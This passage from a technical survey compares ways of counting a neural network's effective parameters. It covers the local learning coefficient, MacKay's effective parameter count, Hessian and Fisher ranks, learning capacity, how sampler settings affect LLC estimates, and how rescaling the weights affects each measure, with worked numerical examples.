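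Their main example has the excess loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero on the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. On the line, one direction is curved and the other is flat, so λ is ½. Near the origin, the loss rises as the eighth power of the distance in both directions, so λ is 2/8 = ¼. The lower λ makes the origin the more degenerate of the two, even though only the line has a flat direction. With enough data, the posterior concentrates at the origin. In 500 sampling runs with 1,000 examples each, the estimated LLC was also lower at the origin on average.

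The example is a good argument against counting flat directions, but a weaker one against the Hessian rank. The rank is 1 on the line and 0 at the origin, so it orders them correctly, even though it does not give the ¼. The reversed rankings in the GELU network are stronger evidence for Lau and colleagues' conclusion.

Bushnaq's bounds are tighter when the Hessian has fewer zero eigenvalues. If a network has a million parameters and a Hessian rank of 990,000, then 2λ is between 990,000 and 995,000. If the rank is 2,000, then 2λ is between 2,000 and 501,000. Models with far more parameters than they need are closer to the second case, so for them the rank gives a lower limit on 2λ but only a loose upper limit.

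The upper limit covers the case where every zero eigenvalue comes from a quartic direction, so it is often too high. In the linear network with 26 parameters, the 14 zero eigenvalues could have added as much as 7 to 2λ but added only 2. Identifying flat directions narrows the range. Excluding the three in this network lowers the upper limit on 2λ from 19 to 17.5.

Bushnaq suggests examining higher derivatives as well. If all the third- and fourth-order terms that involve v are zero, his argument gives (d − r)/6 in place of (d − r)/4. The computation is difficult because the fourth derivatives of a model with d parameters form an array with d⁴ entries.

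## How sample size, prior and the scale of the weights change each count

The bounds on λ in the previous section require the Hessian rank r. This rank is usually unknown for a trained network, because many eigenvalues are tiny and rounding errors make it unclear which are exactly zero. MacKay's count N_eff(z) does not need an exact rank, but it depends on the cut-off z.

### Eigenvalues near zero

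Maddox and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Sagun and colleagues that training makes a few Hessian eigenvalues large and leaves the rest near zero. If the gap between the two groups is wide, any cut-off inside it gives nearly the same count. Suppose ten eigenvalues equal 1 and a million equal 10⁻⁹. N_eff is 10.0 at z = 0.01 and 11.0 at z = 0.001. The exact rank is 1,000,010, but single-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish the small eigenvalues from zero because its relative error is about 10⁻⁷.

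The eigenvalues in Muta and Imaizumi's GELU networks decay gradually, with no such gap, so the count depends heavily on z. For example, if a million eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, N_eff is about 920 at z = 0.01 and about 6,900 at z = 0.001. With a prior precision of 100, these values of z correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so ten times as much data multiplies the count by about 7.5.

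MacKay sets z to α/n and estimates the prior precision α from the data. Maddox and colleagues call z a regularization constant. In a small linear example, they apply the formula to the posterior covariance instead of the Hessian, set z to 5, and report that other values give qualitatively the same results.

A third choice comes from PAC-Bayes bounds on test error. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, use a count proposed by Yang and colleagues, which includes every eigenvalue whose absolute value is at least α/(2(n − 1)). They choose the α that gives the tightest bound. This rule counts each direction as 0 or 1, whereas MacKay's formula can count a fraction of one. In the five-direction model with α = 100 and n = 10,000, the threshold is 0.005 and the count is 4, compared with an N_eff of 3.40. The rule also avoids the large negative terms that can appear in MacKay's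 sum when an eigenvalue is slightly below zero.

Computing only the largest eigenvalues adds another cut-off. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, Maddox and colleagues used the 100 largest, so their count could not exceed 100. They justify this by noting that most of the others are close to zero and contribute little, but there are millions of them, so their contributions can add up. An eigenvalue h contributes at most h/z, so ten million omitted eigenvalues are sure to add less than 1 only if their average is below a ten-millionth of z. If no eigenvalue is negative, the omitted part of the count is at most the trace of the Hessian minus the sum of the computed eigenvalues, all divided by z.

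Muta and Imaizumi propose sorting the eigenvalues by size and treating all those after the first 2λ as zero. With the exact λ, this rule never discards a non-zero eigenvalue, but it may keep some that are zero. When all the weights of the tanh network with 50 hidden units are zero, the rule keeps seven eigenvalues that are all zero.

However, the estimated LLC also has a cut-off, which depends on the strength g of the pull towards the trained weights. In the five-direction model with 10,000 examples and g = 100, twice the estimate is 2.53, and keeping that many eigenvalues would discard at least one of the four non-zero ones. The proposal therefore replaces the choice of z with a choice of g.

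### A quadratic term and a quartic term

The exact λ describes what happens as the tolerated loss goes to zero, but a finite data set never reaches that limit. With one parameter w, suppose the excess loss is

0.001w² + w⁴.

The Hessian eigenvalue is 0.002, so the minimum is regular and λ is exactly ½. With 10,000 examples and α = 1, the cut-off is 0.0001 and half of MacKay's count is 0.48, close to its limit of ½.

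Sampling gives much lower values. Under the ordinary posterior (β = 1), n times the average excess loss is 0.27. At the estimator's usual inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, the estimated LLC is 0.25, the value for a pure quartic loss.

The reason is the width of the distribution.

1. The two terms of the loss are equal at w² = 0.001, or |w| = 0.032. Further out, the quartic term is larger.
2. If the quartic term alone determined the distribution, the draws would spread over a width of about (nβ)^(−1/4). For nβ = 10,000 this is 0.1, well outside the quadratic region.
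3. The width shrinks to 0.032 when nβ reaches a million. Beyond that, most draws fall where the quadratic term dominates.

The crossover therefore comes at a million examples with β = 1, and at about 17 million with β = 1/log n, when n/log n reaches a million. At the crossover, the sampled value is 0.37, roughly halfway between ¼ and ½.

| Examples | Half of MacKay's count (α = 1) | Sampled value at β = 1 (g = 1) | Estimated LLC at β = 1/log n (g = 1) |
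|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 10 billion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sampler's higher temperature explains only part of the difference at 10,000 examples. With the cut-off that matches the sampler, g log n/n, half of MacKay's count is 0.34, still well above 0.25.

The inequality N_eff(z) ≤ 2λ always holds for the exact λ, which is a limit, but it can fail when a finite-sample estimate replaces λ. It fails here, where N_eff is 0.95 and twice the estimated LLC is 0.51.

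For a loss ½hw² + qw⁴, the crossover is at nβ = 4q/h², while MacKay's count reaches one half at n = α/h. In the example, these values are 1,000,000 and 500. If h were ten times smaller, MacKay's count would need ten times as many examples to reach one half, but the crossover would need a hundred times as many. Between the two points, MacKay's count is close to 1 even though the direction still behaves as quartic. A network whose eigenvalues decay gradually may have many such directions at any practical sample size.

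MacKay's count can be interpreted as the fraction by which the data reduce the prior variance, or as twice the slope of the complexity penalty against log n. These two quantities are equal on a quadratic loss but differ in this example, where the count is 0.95. The prior standard deviation is 1, and the Hessian predicts a posterior standard deviation of 0.22. The true one is only 0.057 because the quartic term rules out larger weights, so the data remove 99.7 percent of the variance, more than the count implies. The true slope is 0.27, which is less than the 0.48 implied by the count.

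### Learning capacity

Chen and colleagues define a count that depends on the sample size n. It comes from LaMont and Wiggins's analogy with physics, in which n corresponds to the inverse temperature. Lau and colleagues describe the count as a finite-n version of the learning coefficient.

Let F(n) be the free energy after n examples, averaged over possible data sets. Its rate of increase, U(n), is approximately the average loss on a new example when the model predicts by averaging over the posterior. The learning capacity is

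C(n) = −n² dU/dn.

For large n, the free energy is about nL(w₀) + λ log n, so U(n) is about L(w₀) + λ/n. Differentiating U(n) with respect to n and multiplying by −n² leaves λ.

When the multiplicity m is above 1, the log log n term slows the approach to this limit. The product model y = abx with a true slope of zero has λ = ½ and m = 2. For this model, the two terms together give a learning capacity of 0.38 at 10,000 examples.

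On a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior centred at the loss's minimum, the learning capacity and the strict heat capacity both equal half the sum of the squared shares in MacKay's count. In the five-direction model with α = 100 and n = 10,000, the learning capacity is 1.53, half of MacKay's count is 1.70, and λ is 2. For the loss 0.001w² + w⁴ with a flat prior, the learning capacity at 10,000 examples is 0.26, close to the sampled value.

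To estimate C(n) for a network, Chen and colleagues measure how its test loss falls with more data.

1. They choose about 15 sample sizes. For each one they draw four data sets and split each into five parts.
2. They hold out one part at a time, train five networks from different random starting weights on the others, and measure the loss on the held-out part. This takes 100 networks per sample size.
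3. They fit a curve to the average losses and differentiate it.

Differentiating amplifies small errors in the losses. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues assume that C(n) is an S-shaped function of log n, a/(1 + exp(b − c log n)), and fit its integral to the measured losses. They chose this shape because earlier polynomial fits had suggested it.

MacKay's formula gives one reason for the shape. Each eigenvalue h_i contributes a share n h_i/(n h_i + α), which is a logistic function of log n with its midpoint at n = α/h_i. The sum of these shares is a single S-shaped curve if the eigenvalues are similar, but it rises slowly over a wide range of sample sizes if they span many orders of magnitude.

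On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 78,902 weights had a learning capacity of 609 ± 560 at 50,000 examples. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 43,746 weights, had 231 ± 204. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a wide residual network with 298,542 weights had 5,805 ± 1,145. Each estimate is less than 2 percent of the network's number of weights, but the uncertainties on MNIST are almost as large as the estimates.

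Networks with different architectures had the same learning capacity on small samples but different capacities on large ones. For many of them, capacity levelled off at both small and large sample sizes, which Chen and colleagues compare to the freezing of degrees of freedom in physical systems. The fitted curves alone are weak evidence of a plateau because an S-shaped curve always levels off, although polynomial fits gave similar estimates. Two of the networks, a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent one trained on text, had not levelled off at the largest sample sizes.

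Chen and colleagues also compared the learning capacity with the hard-threshold count from the PAC-Bayes bound. The two were of the same order of magnitude, and both were far smaller than the number of weights. Across sample sizes, their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network, but for LeNet it was 0.2 and not statistically significant.

The learning capacity averages over networks trained from many starting points and on many data sets, whereas the LLC describes a single trained solution. Computing the learning capacity also requires no weights, so Chen and colleagues could apply it to random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. However, the theory concerns the loss of predictions averaged over the posterior, while the procedure measures the loss of individually trained networks. For a singular model, these two losses may fall at different rates as the sample grows,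 so the measured capacity may differ from λ even with unlimited data.

### Settings of the sampler

The estimated LLC depends on the length of the sampling run as well as on g. On a quadratic loss with a weak pull, a run of t steps of size s ends before the draws have fully spread out in directions with curvature well below 1/(st·nβ). Each of these directions then adds an amount roughly proportional to its curvature, instead of ½.

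The length of the run can matter more than g. In one set of measurements on ResNet18, Lau and colleagues took 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷ with g = 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600. The pull from g gives a curvature cut-off of 0.0002, but the length of the run gives one of about 0.36. If the loss were quadratic, the run would have been far too short to measure directions with curvature between these two values.

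Lau and colleagues warn that if the loss is still rising slowly at the end of a run, the estimate of λ can be far too low. Slow directions are easy to miss when the loss is noisy. For ResNet18, where the true λ is unknown, they compare only estimates made with the same settings. This reduces the problem, but two networks may still differ in how much of their curvature lies below the cut-off.

For the step size, they propose a diagnostic from an older sampling method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA accepts or rejects each step with a probability that corrects for numerical error. Lau and colleagues compute this probability for a fraction of the steps without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower value indicates too much numerical error, so the step size should be reduced. (The article prints "increase" at this point, which contradicts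 its own explanation.)

Larger networks needed smaller steps. For deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷ at about a thousand parameters, and 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 100 million. The step size times the number of steps, st, therefore fell from 0.005 to 0.001. They also increased the data from 100,000 to a million examples, which raised nβ about eightfold and more than offset the fall in st.

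Using random batches instead of the whole data set seems to cause less trouble. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with full MALA on a small ReLU network, with data sets from 100 to 100,000 examples, and the estimates agreed. However, both samplers used the same step size, so the comparison might not reveal whether the runs were too short for both.

The assumed noise level also affects the count. If a regression model assumes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its loss is the squared error divided by 2σ². Reducing σ tenfold multiplies every Hessian eigenvalue by 100, which for a quadratic loss has the same effect on the count as reducing the cut-off 100-fold. When the data contain real noise, they determine σ, but in problems without noise the experimenter has to choose it.

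Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, had to make this choice for a network trained to satisfy the heat equation. The training data were points in space and time, and the loss was the squared error with which the network's output satisfied the equation at those points. With σ = 1, g = 1 and 256 points, the estimated LLC was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed he tried. With σ = 0.1, the estimates were slightly but consistently higher, as expected with a lower cut-off.

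With σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, because the sampler found lower losses than that of the trained weights. Barajas-Solano points out that training does not guarantee an exact minimum. A smaller σ acts like a lower temperature, so the sampler is more likely to move downhill from an imperfect solution than to spread around it. The agreement between runs at σ = 1 is good evidence that the measurement is repeatable, but the value of 9.5 is specific to one choice of settings.

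### The same function at another scale

Two networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes. In the loss (ab − 1)², for example, ab = 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at the first point and 200.02 at the second. With z = 4, MacKay's count is 0.50 at the first point and 0.98 at the second, while the exact local learning coefficient λ is ½ at both.

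Larger networks can be rescaled in the same way. Dividing a rectified linear unit's input weights and bias by a positive number c divides its output by c, and multiplying its output weights by c then restores the original function. This rescaling multiplies the curvature by c² in directions that involve only the input weights and bias, and divides it by c² in directions that involve only the output weights.

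Dinh and colleagues used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) to challenge the proposal that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. In Muta and Imaizumi's summary, a change of parameters can alter this kind of flatness arbitrarily without changing the function, so curvature alone cannot explain how well the function predicts. The objection applies to N_eff(z) at a fixed z, but not to the Hessian rank, which smooth changes of coordinates preserve at a minimum.

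Lau and colleagues prove that the exact λ is also unaffected by such changes. If a smooth map with a smooth inverse takes one set of coordinates to another, and corresponding points have the same loss, then they also have the same λ.

1. Write V(ε) for the volume of parameters near the minimum with excess loss below ε in the old coordinates, and Ṽ(ε) for the volume of the same set in the new ones.
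2. By the change-of-variables formula, Ṽ(ε) is the integral over the old set of the factor by which φ stretches volume. This factor is the absolute value of the determinant of φ's matrix of first derivatives.
3. Close to the minimum, the factor lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, because φ and its inverse are both smooth. Therefore c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).
4. A constant factor cannot change the exponent of ε or the power of the logarithm, so λ and the multiplicity m are the same in both coordinates.

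The volume itself does change. In the example, the parameters with (ab − 1)² < ε form a narrow strip along the curve ab = 1, with width 1.41√ε at (1, 1) and 0.20√ε at (10, 0.1). Within small discs of equal radius centred on these points, the strip has about seven times as much area at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1) for every small ε, but both areas shrink as ε^(1/2).

If the prior density is the same at both points, the narrower strip's smaller area also raises its free energy by log 7.07, or 1.96. This amount does not grow with n, so it does not affect λ, but it is not negligible at 10,000 examples, where λ log n is 4.6.

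The proof does not cover every way of rewriting a model. If the excess loss is w² and w = u³, the loss becomes u⁶, and λ falls from ½ to ⅙. The map from u to w is smooth, but its inverse has an infinite slope at zero, so step 3 fails. The proof also does not cover replacing one weight with a product of two, because that changes the number of parameters. Rescaling the weights does not change λ, but λ does depend on how the model builds its functions from them.

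### The prior as a unit of measurement

Defenders of MacKay's count can reply that curvature has no meaning until a prior sets its scale, as one does in his calculation. Changing a weight's units and converting the prior to match multiplies the curvature and the prior precision by the same factor, so the count does not change.

Under a Gaussian prior with the same precision for both weights, the point (10, 0.1) is also much less probable than (1, 1), because its squared weights add up to 100.01 instead of 2. Weight decay penalizes this sum, so during training it moves the weights along the curve ab = 1 until they are equally large.

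With a cut-off that comes from such a prior, the two counts in the example are also much closer. The penalized loss, divided by n, is

(ab − 1)² + (z/2)(a² + b²).

When z is 2 or more, the loss with the prior included has its minimum at a = b = 0, so a prior strong enough to give z = 4 would have removed both solutions. At z = 0.01, the best weights have a product of 0.995, and the count is 0.998 at (1, 1) and 0.99995 at (10, 0.1). The difference between the counts of 0.50 and 0.98 at z = 4 arises only if z is chosen independently of training.

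This defence is weaker for networks trained without weight decay. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant in the example, so the starting weights determine where on the curve training ends. The loss then sets no scale for a and b, so an analyst who adds a prior afterwards is choosing one.

Maddox and colleagues note that batch normalization also causes this problem, and they respond by comparing only models with the same parameterization. This rules out comparisons across different coordinates, but (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two settings of the same model in the same coordinates, so the restriction is sufficient only if training gives the compared networks similar scales.

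MacKay's use of several prior precisions offers a more complete solution, in which a and b have separate precisions, each estimated from the data. Each precision is then a count divided by a squared weight, so when a becomes ten times larger and b ten times smaller, a's precision becomes 100 times smaller and b's 100 times larger. If both precisions correspond to z = 4 at (1, 1), they correspond to 0.04 and 400 at (10, 0.1), and the count is 0.50 at both points. The same argument works for a layer of rectified linear units, as long as all the weights sharing a precision are multiplied by the same factor.

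### Rescaling and the estimated LLC

Unlike λ, the estimated LLC can change when the weights are rescaled. The sampler's pull toward w*, (g/2)‖w − w*‖², is equally strong in every direction of the coordinates it uses, so it fixes a scale as MacKay's prior does. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the sampler cut-off were 4, the estimate would be 0.25 at (1, 1) and 0.49 at (10, 0.1). At the usual settings of g = 1 and 10,000 examples, the cut-off is 0.0009 and the quadratic formula gives nearly ½ at both points.

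Step size causes a more immediate problem. If rescaling multiplies the largest curvature by 10,000, the sampler needs steps about 10,000 times smaller to remain stable. Rescaling also flattens other directions, so the sampler needs more steps to spread out along them.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on small ReLU networks. They rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated LLC stayed constant up to statistical error. To make the test feasible, they added a preconditioner to the sampler, a matrix that sets a different step size for each layer. They chose its entries by hand from the known rescaling factor and computed the loss on the full data set instead of random batches.

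The test therefore uses a sampler that already has the right step sizes. Lau and colleagues say practical use would require learning the preconditioner during sampling, and they describe the rescaling as an easy case to check, not a general test of invariance.

The quadratic formula would suggest a worse result for a pull of ordinary strength. Consider a direction of curvature 1 that involves only the second layer, with g = 1 and 10,000 examples. Multiplying that layer's weights by 100 reduces the curvature to 0.0001, and the direction's contribution to the estimated LLC falls from 0.4995 to 0.05. Lau and colleagues saw no such drop at much larger factors, so the pull probably had little effect in their test.

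## Hessian and Fisher counts proposed for deep networks

To apply MacKay's count to a deep network, a researcher has to choose a curvature matrix and estimate its eigenvalues without writing the matrix out, because with 10 million weights it would have 10¹⁴ entries. Proposals since 2019 differ in the matrix and the approximation they use. Most of these counts tend to the rank of some matrix as the amount of data grows, and that rank can be below or above 2λ.

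### Four curvature matrices

The Hessian of a network's loss has two parts. Write J_i for the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the weights. For a classifier that turns its outputs f_k into probabilities p_k with the softmax function, Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, derive the equivalent of

H = (1/n) Σ_i J_iᵀ C_i J_i + (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik) ∇²f_k(x_i).

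Here y_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and C_i is the covariance matrix of a label drawn from the predicted probabilities. The first sum is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second is a residual term, which vanishes when the predictions match the labels. Singh and colleagues' outer-product and functional parts are the corresponding terms for the squared loss.

With squared error or softmax cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix if both average over the same inputs. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the data instead of labels drawn from the model.

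| Matrix | What it averages over the examples | Negative eigenvalues | When it equals the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss | Possible | |
| Gauss–Newton | J_iᵀC_iJ_i | Never | The residual term is zero |
| Fisher | Products of derivatives of log p, with labels drawn from the model | Never | As for Gauss–Newton, with the usual losses |
| Empirical Fisher | The same products, with the observed labels | Never | The model reproduces the true distribution and n is very large |

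The empirical Fisher matrix can fail badly on a network that overfits. If a regression network passes through every training point, the gradient of the loss on each example is zero, so the empirical Fisher matrix is zero too. The other three matrices agree in this case and can have many positive eigenvalues. The names are also inconsistent. For example, Sun and Nielsen call the Hessian the "observed" Fisher information.

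For classifiers, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix can give different counts even when the predictions are good. Suppose a classifier with two weights, a and b, predicts "yes" with log-odds ab, all 10,000 examples have the label "yes", and the prior precision is 100, so the cut-off z is 0.01. The penalized loss is lowest at a = b = 2.14, where the predicted probability of "yes" is 0.99. The Fisher eigenvalues there are 0.091 and 0, which give a count of 0.90. The Hessian eigenvalues are 0.081 and 0.010, which give a count of 1.39.

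The predictions depend only on the product ab, so a count above one is hard to justify. The count exceeds one because the penalty stopped training short of a perfect fit. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount reduces the product slightly, which raises the loss, so the Hessian has a second curved direction.

Sun and Nielsen assume that a trained network predicts its training labels with near certainty, which makes the Hessian and the Fisher matrix equal. However, the residuals and C_i both shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The two matrices are equal at certainty because both are zero, but short of certainty, confidence alone doesn't make their difference small relative to the size of the matrices.

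The Hessian and Fisher counts differ most before training. At a = b = 0, the Fisher matrix of the same classifier is zero, so its count is also zero. The Hessian eigenvalues are ½ and −½. A strongly negative eigenvalue adds slightly more than one to MacKay's sum, so the Hessian count is 2.0.

### The leading eigenvalues of the Hessian

Maddox and colleagues revived MacKay's count for modern networks in 2020. They use the Hessian of the training loss and estimate its largest eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which needs only Hessian-vector products. Automatic differentiation computes each product in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute a gradient.

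1. Start with a random vector and multiply it by the Hessian.
2. Remove from the result its components along the earlier vectors, rescale it to length one, and multiply again.
3. After 100 steps, express the Hessian in terms of the 100 vectors. This gives a 100-by-100 matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian.
4. Put these eigenvalues into the sum of h_i/(h_i + z).

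The whole calculation therefore takes a few hundred gradient evaluations on the training set. Maddox and colleagues train with randomly cropped and flipped images but turn off this augmentation when computing eigenvalues, so that every matrix-vector product uses the same loss. They note that the method would recover every non-zero eigenvalue if run for as many steps as the matrix's rank.

The paper's stated prior is hard to reconcile with its weight decay. The paper uses a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and describes it as a Gaussian prior with a variance of about 1,000. If the penalty applies to the average loss over 50,000 images, z equals the weight decay, so the prior precision is 5 and the variance is 0.2. A variance of 1,000 would correspond to a z of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and far more directions would be counted.

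With all the eigenvalues, the count tends to the Hessian rank r as z goes to zero. Maddox and colleagues prove an identity for the remaining gap:

r − N_eff(H, z) = N_eff(H⁺, 1/z),

where H⁺ inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. In the five-direction model, with eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, the gap at z = 0.01 is 0.60. The inverted eigenvalues are 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and with a cut-off of 100 they contribute 0.001, 0.010, 0.091 and 0.500, which also add up to 0.60.

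A count based on curvature can only describe what a network has learned if the curvature changes during training. Theory predicts that the curvature of infinitely wide networks stays constant. Maddox and colleagues cite several studies in which the Hessian of real networks, even very wide ones, changes. They also report that preliminary experiments with the Fisher matrix and the neural tangent kernel gave results similar to those with the Hessian. The kernel is JJᵀ, where J stacks the derivatives for all the examples. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JᵀJ, so it gives the Gauss–Newton count for squared error. It also takes less memory to store when there are more weights than training outputs.

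### Linearizing the network

The linearized Laplace method replaces a network with its tangent at the trained weights, f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*), which is linear in the weights. With squared error, the Hessian of this linear model's loss is the Gauss–Newton matrix G at every w, so MacKay's formulas apply exactly and no eigenvalue is negative. As n grows, the effective parameter count tends to the rank of G, which equals r at a perfect fit with squared error.

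*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer et al., 2021) uses the Laplace evidence to choose prior precisions during training. Its less computationally demanding variants keep only one block of G per layer and approximate each block with a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the block has 69 billion entries and the two small matrices have about 524,000 in total. Each eigenvalue of the product is an eigenvalue of one small matrix times an eigenvalue of the other.

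Dropping the entries that connect different layers can inflate the count. The product model y = abx is a network with one weight per layer. At (a, b) = (2, 3), its Gauss–Newton matrix has eigenvalues 13 and 0, but its two diagonal blocks are 9 and 4. At z = 0.01, the full matrix gives a count of 0.999, while the blocks give 1.996 because a and b each count as a parameter.

Sun and Nielsen prove that the flat directions within the individual layers add up to at most the number of flat directions in the whole network. The ranks of the blocks therefore add up to at least the rank of the full matrix, so a block approximation can overstate the rank but never understate it. In the product model with a true slope of 6, the block count tends to 2, although r and 2λ are both 1. So the inequality N_eff(z) ≤ 2λ holds for the exact Hessian but not for a block approximation.

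*Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models* (Antorán et al., 2023) keeps the connections between layers by sampling from the posterior of the linearized model.

1. Draw a weight vector v₀ from the prior and a random number of variance 1 for each training output.
2. Find the weight change v that minimizes half the squared difference between Jv and the random numbers, plus (α/2)‖v − v₀‖². The result is an exact draw from the posterior, centred at zero.
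3. Compute ‖Jv‖². Its average over many draws is N_eff(α/n).

Each draw requires solving a linear regression with as many weights as the network, but few draws are needed when the count is large. In the five-direction model, a single draw has a mean of 3.40 and a standard deviation of 2.5. With 10,000 effective parameters, the standard deviation of one draw is at most 1.4 percent of the mean.

This calculation is also twice the LLC estimate for the linearized network, with inverse temperature β = 1 and localization strength g = α. The two families of methods therefore differ here only in the loss they sample. Linearizing removes the higher-order terms, so a quartic direction adds nothing to Antorán and colleagues' count but adds up to ¼ to the estimated LLC.

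### Averaging the Fisher matrix over parameter space

A different line of work measures a whole model family instead of one trained network. Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest encoding of itself and the data together. For a regular model with Fisher matrix F(w), the cost of the model is

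(d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √det F(w) dw,

up to terms that vanish as n grows. The usual interpretation takes d as the dimension and the integral as a separate geometric complexity. Berezniuk and colleagues instead combine the two into one dimension that depends on n.

With n observations, two parameter settings are distinguishable only if their Fisher distance is of order 1/√n or more. Berezniuk and colleagues therefore count how many boxes of that size cover the parameter space. If the space is a unit cube and the Fisher matrix is constant with eigenvalues f_i, covering it along direction i takes about √(n f_i/2π) boxes, and at least one. They approximate this number with √(1 + n f_i/2π) and multiply over the directions to get the total. Dividing the logarithm of the total by the logarithm of 1/(box size) gives a box-counting dimension, as used for fractals.

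For a Fisher matrix that varies with w, the definition averages over the parameter region, whose volume is V:

D_n = 2 log[(1/V) ∫ √det(I + (n/2π) F̂(w)) dw] / log(n/2π).

F̂ is the Fisher matrix, rescaled so that its average trace is d. This makes the result independent of the overall scale of the weights and means that only eigenvalues above about 2π/n count.

If the Fisher matrix is constant, the logarithm in the numerator is MacKay's contraction penalty for the rescaled eigenvalues, with a prior precision of 2π. N_eff is twice the slope of that penalty against log n. D_n is twice the whole penalty divided by log(n/2π), so it converges much more slowly than N_eff. If the constant matrix has the eigenvalues of the five-direction model, D_n rises from 2.96 at 10,000 examples to 3.35 at a million and 3.70 at 10¹², towards a limit of 4.

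Berezniuk and colleagues prove that D_n tends to d if the Fisher matrix is invertible. The same formula gives the limit for singular models. They also note that convergence is slow when the eigenvalues are widely spread, and in simulations of simple networks they found dimensions far below d even for large n.

1. At a point where the Fisher matrix has rank k, the square root of the determinant grows as n^(k/2).
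2. The average over the region therefore grows with the highest power that occurs on a positive volume. For an analytic model, the rank takes its maximum value R everywhere except on a set of volume zero.
3. The logarithm of the average grows as (R/2) log n, so D_n tends to R.

The averaging gives no special weight to the true function or the trained solution. In the model y = w³x with a true slope of zero, the excess loss is ½w⁶, so 2λ is ⅓ and the Hessian rank is 0. D_n tends to 1 because the Fisher matrix vanishes only at w = 0. The difference can be large. For a tanh network with one input, one output and 50 hidden units, R is 100, while 2λ is about 7.07 when the true function and all the weights are zero.

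Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Quantum Neural Networks*, adapted this dimension to compare quantum and classical networks, replacing n with a multiple of n/log n. This slows the convergence but leaves the limit at R. Their *Effective Dimension of Machine Learning Models*, also from 2021, averages over a ball around the trained weights instead of the whole space. The measure then depends on training, but any ball of fixed radius still consists almost entirely of points with rank R, so the limit is still R.

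Later proposals change the normalization or the covering. *A Two-Scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (2024) divides the parameter space into medium-sized cells and covers each cell with small Fisher balls. The measure is a weighted average of the parameter count d and an effective dimension. For a degenerate model, any fixed positive weight on d raises the large-sample value above R and takes it further from 2λ in the examples above.

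*Fisher Width* (2026) defines an effective Fisher dimension as the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, and uses it in place of d in a local bound on test error. Computing it takes little work, because random vectors can estimate the trace and a few Lanczos steps give the largest eigenvalue. It never exceeds the rank, and its formula doesn't contain n. In the five-direction model it is 11.11/10, or 1.11, for any amount of data. If the largest eigenvalue rises from 10 to 100, the dimension falls to 1.01, although the data then determine one weight more precisely and the others as precisely as before. The dimension therefore describes how unevenly the curvature is distributed rather than how many parameters the data determine.

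### Local dimensionality and description length

Sun and Nielsen define the local dimensionality at a point in parameter space as the rank of the Fisher matrix there, after averaging the matrix over the training inputs. For a classifier with d parameters, m classes and n training examples, they prove that this rank is at most the smaller of d and (m − 1)n. Each example can add at most m − 1 to the rank because adding the same number to all m outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With 10 classes and 50,000 images, the rank is at most 450,000, however wide or deep the network is.

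A network can lose rank in several ways. A saturated unit gives the same output for every input, so small changes to its input weights have no effect. Two units with identical input weights and biases can trade output weight between them. A rectified linear unit's input and output weights can be rescaled. Vanishing gradients also make some eigenvalues extremely small.

An earlier version of the work, *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, separates degeneracy due to the network's structure from degeneracy due to a lack of data. This distinction matters when comparing with λ, because λ depends on the population loss. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights and is trained on 100 examples with one output each. Its Fisher matrix on the training inputs has rank at most 100, but 2λ can be 1,000. This gap comes from having too few examples, not from higher-order terms, and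 disappears with more data.

Sun and Nielsen then derive a description length for the data. With a Gaussian prior of precision α, and in the notation used for MacKay's count, its complexity part is

(d/2) log n + ½ Σ log(h_i + α/n) + terms that do not grow with n.

The first term is the BIC penalty. In the second, any direction in which h_i + α/n is below 1 contributes a negative amount, which Sun and Nielsen call "negative complexity". They use it to explain how a network can become simpler as it gains parameters.

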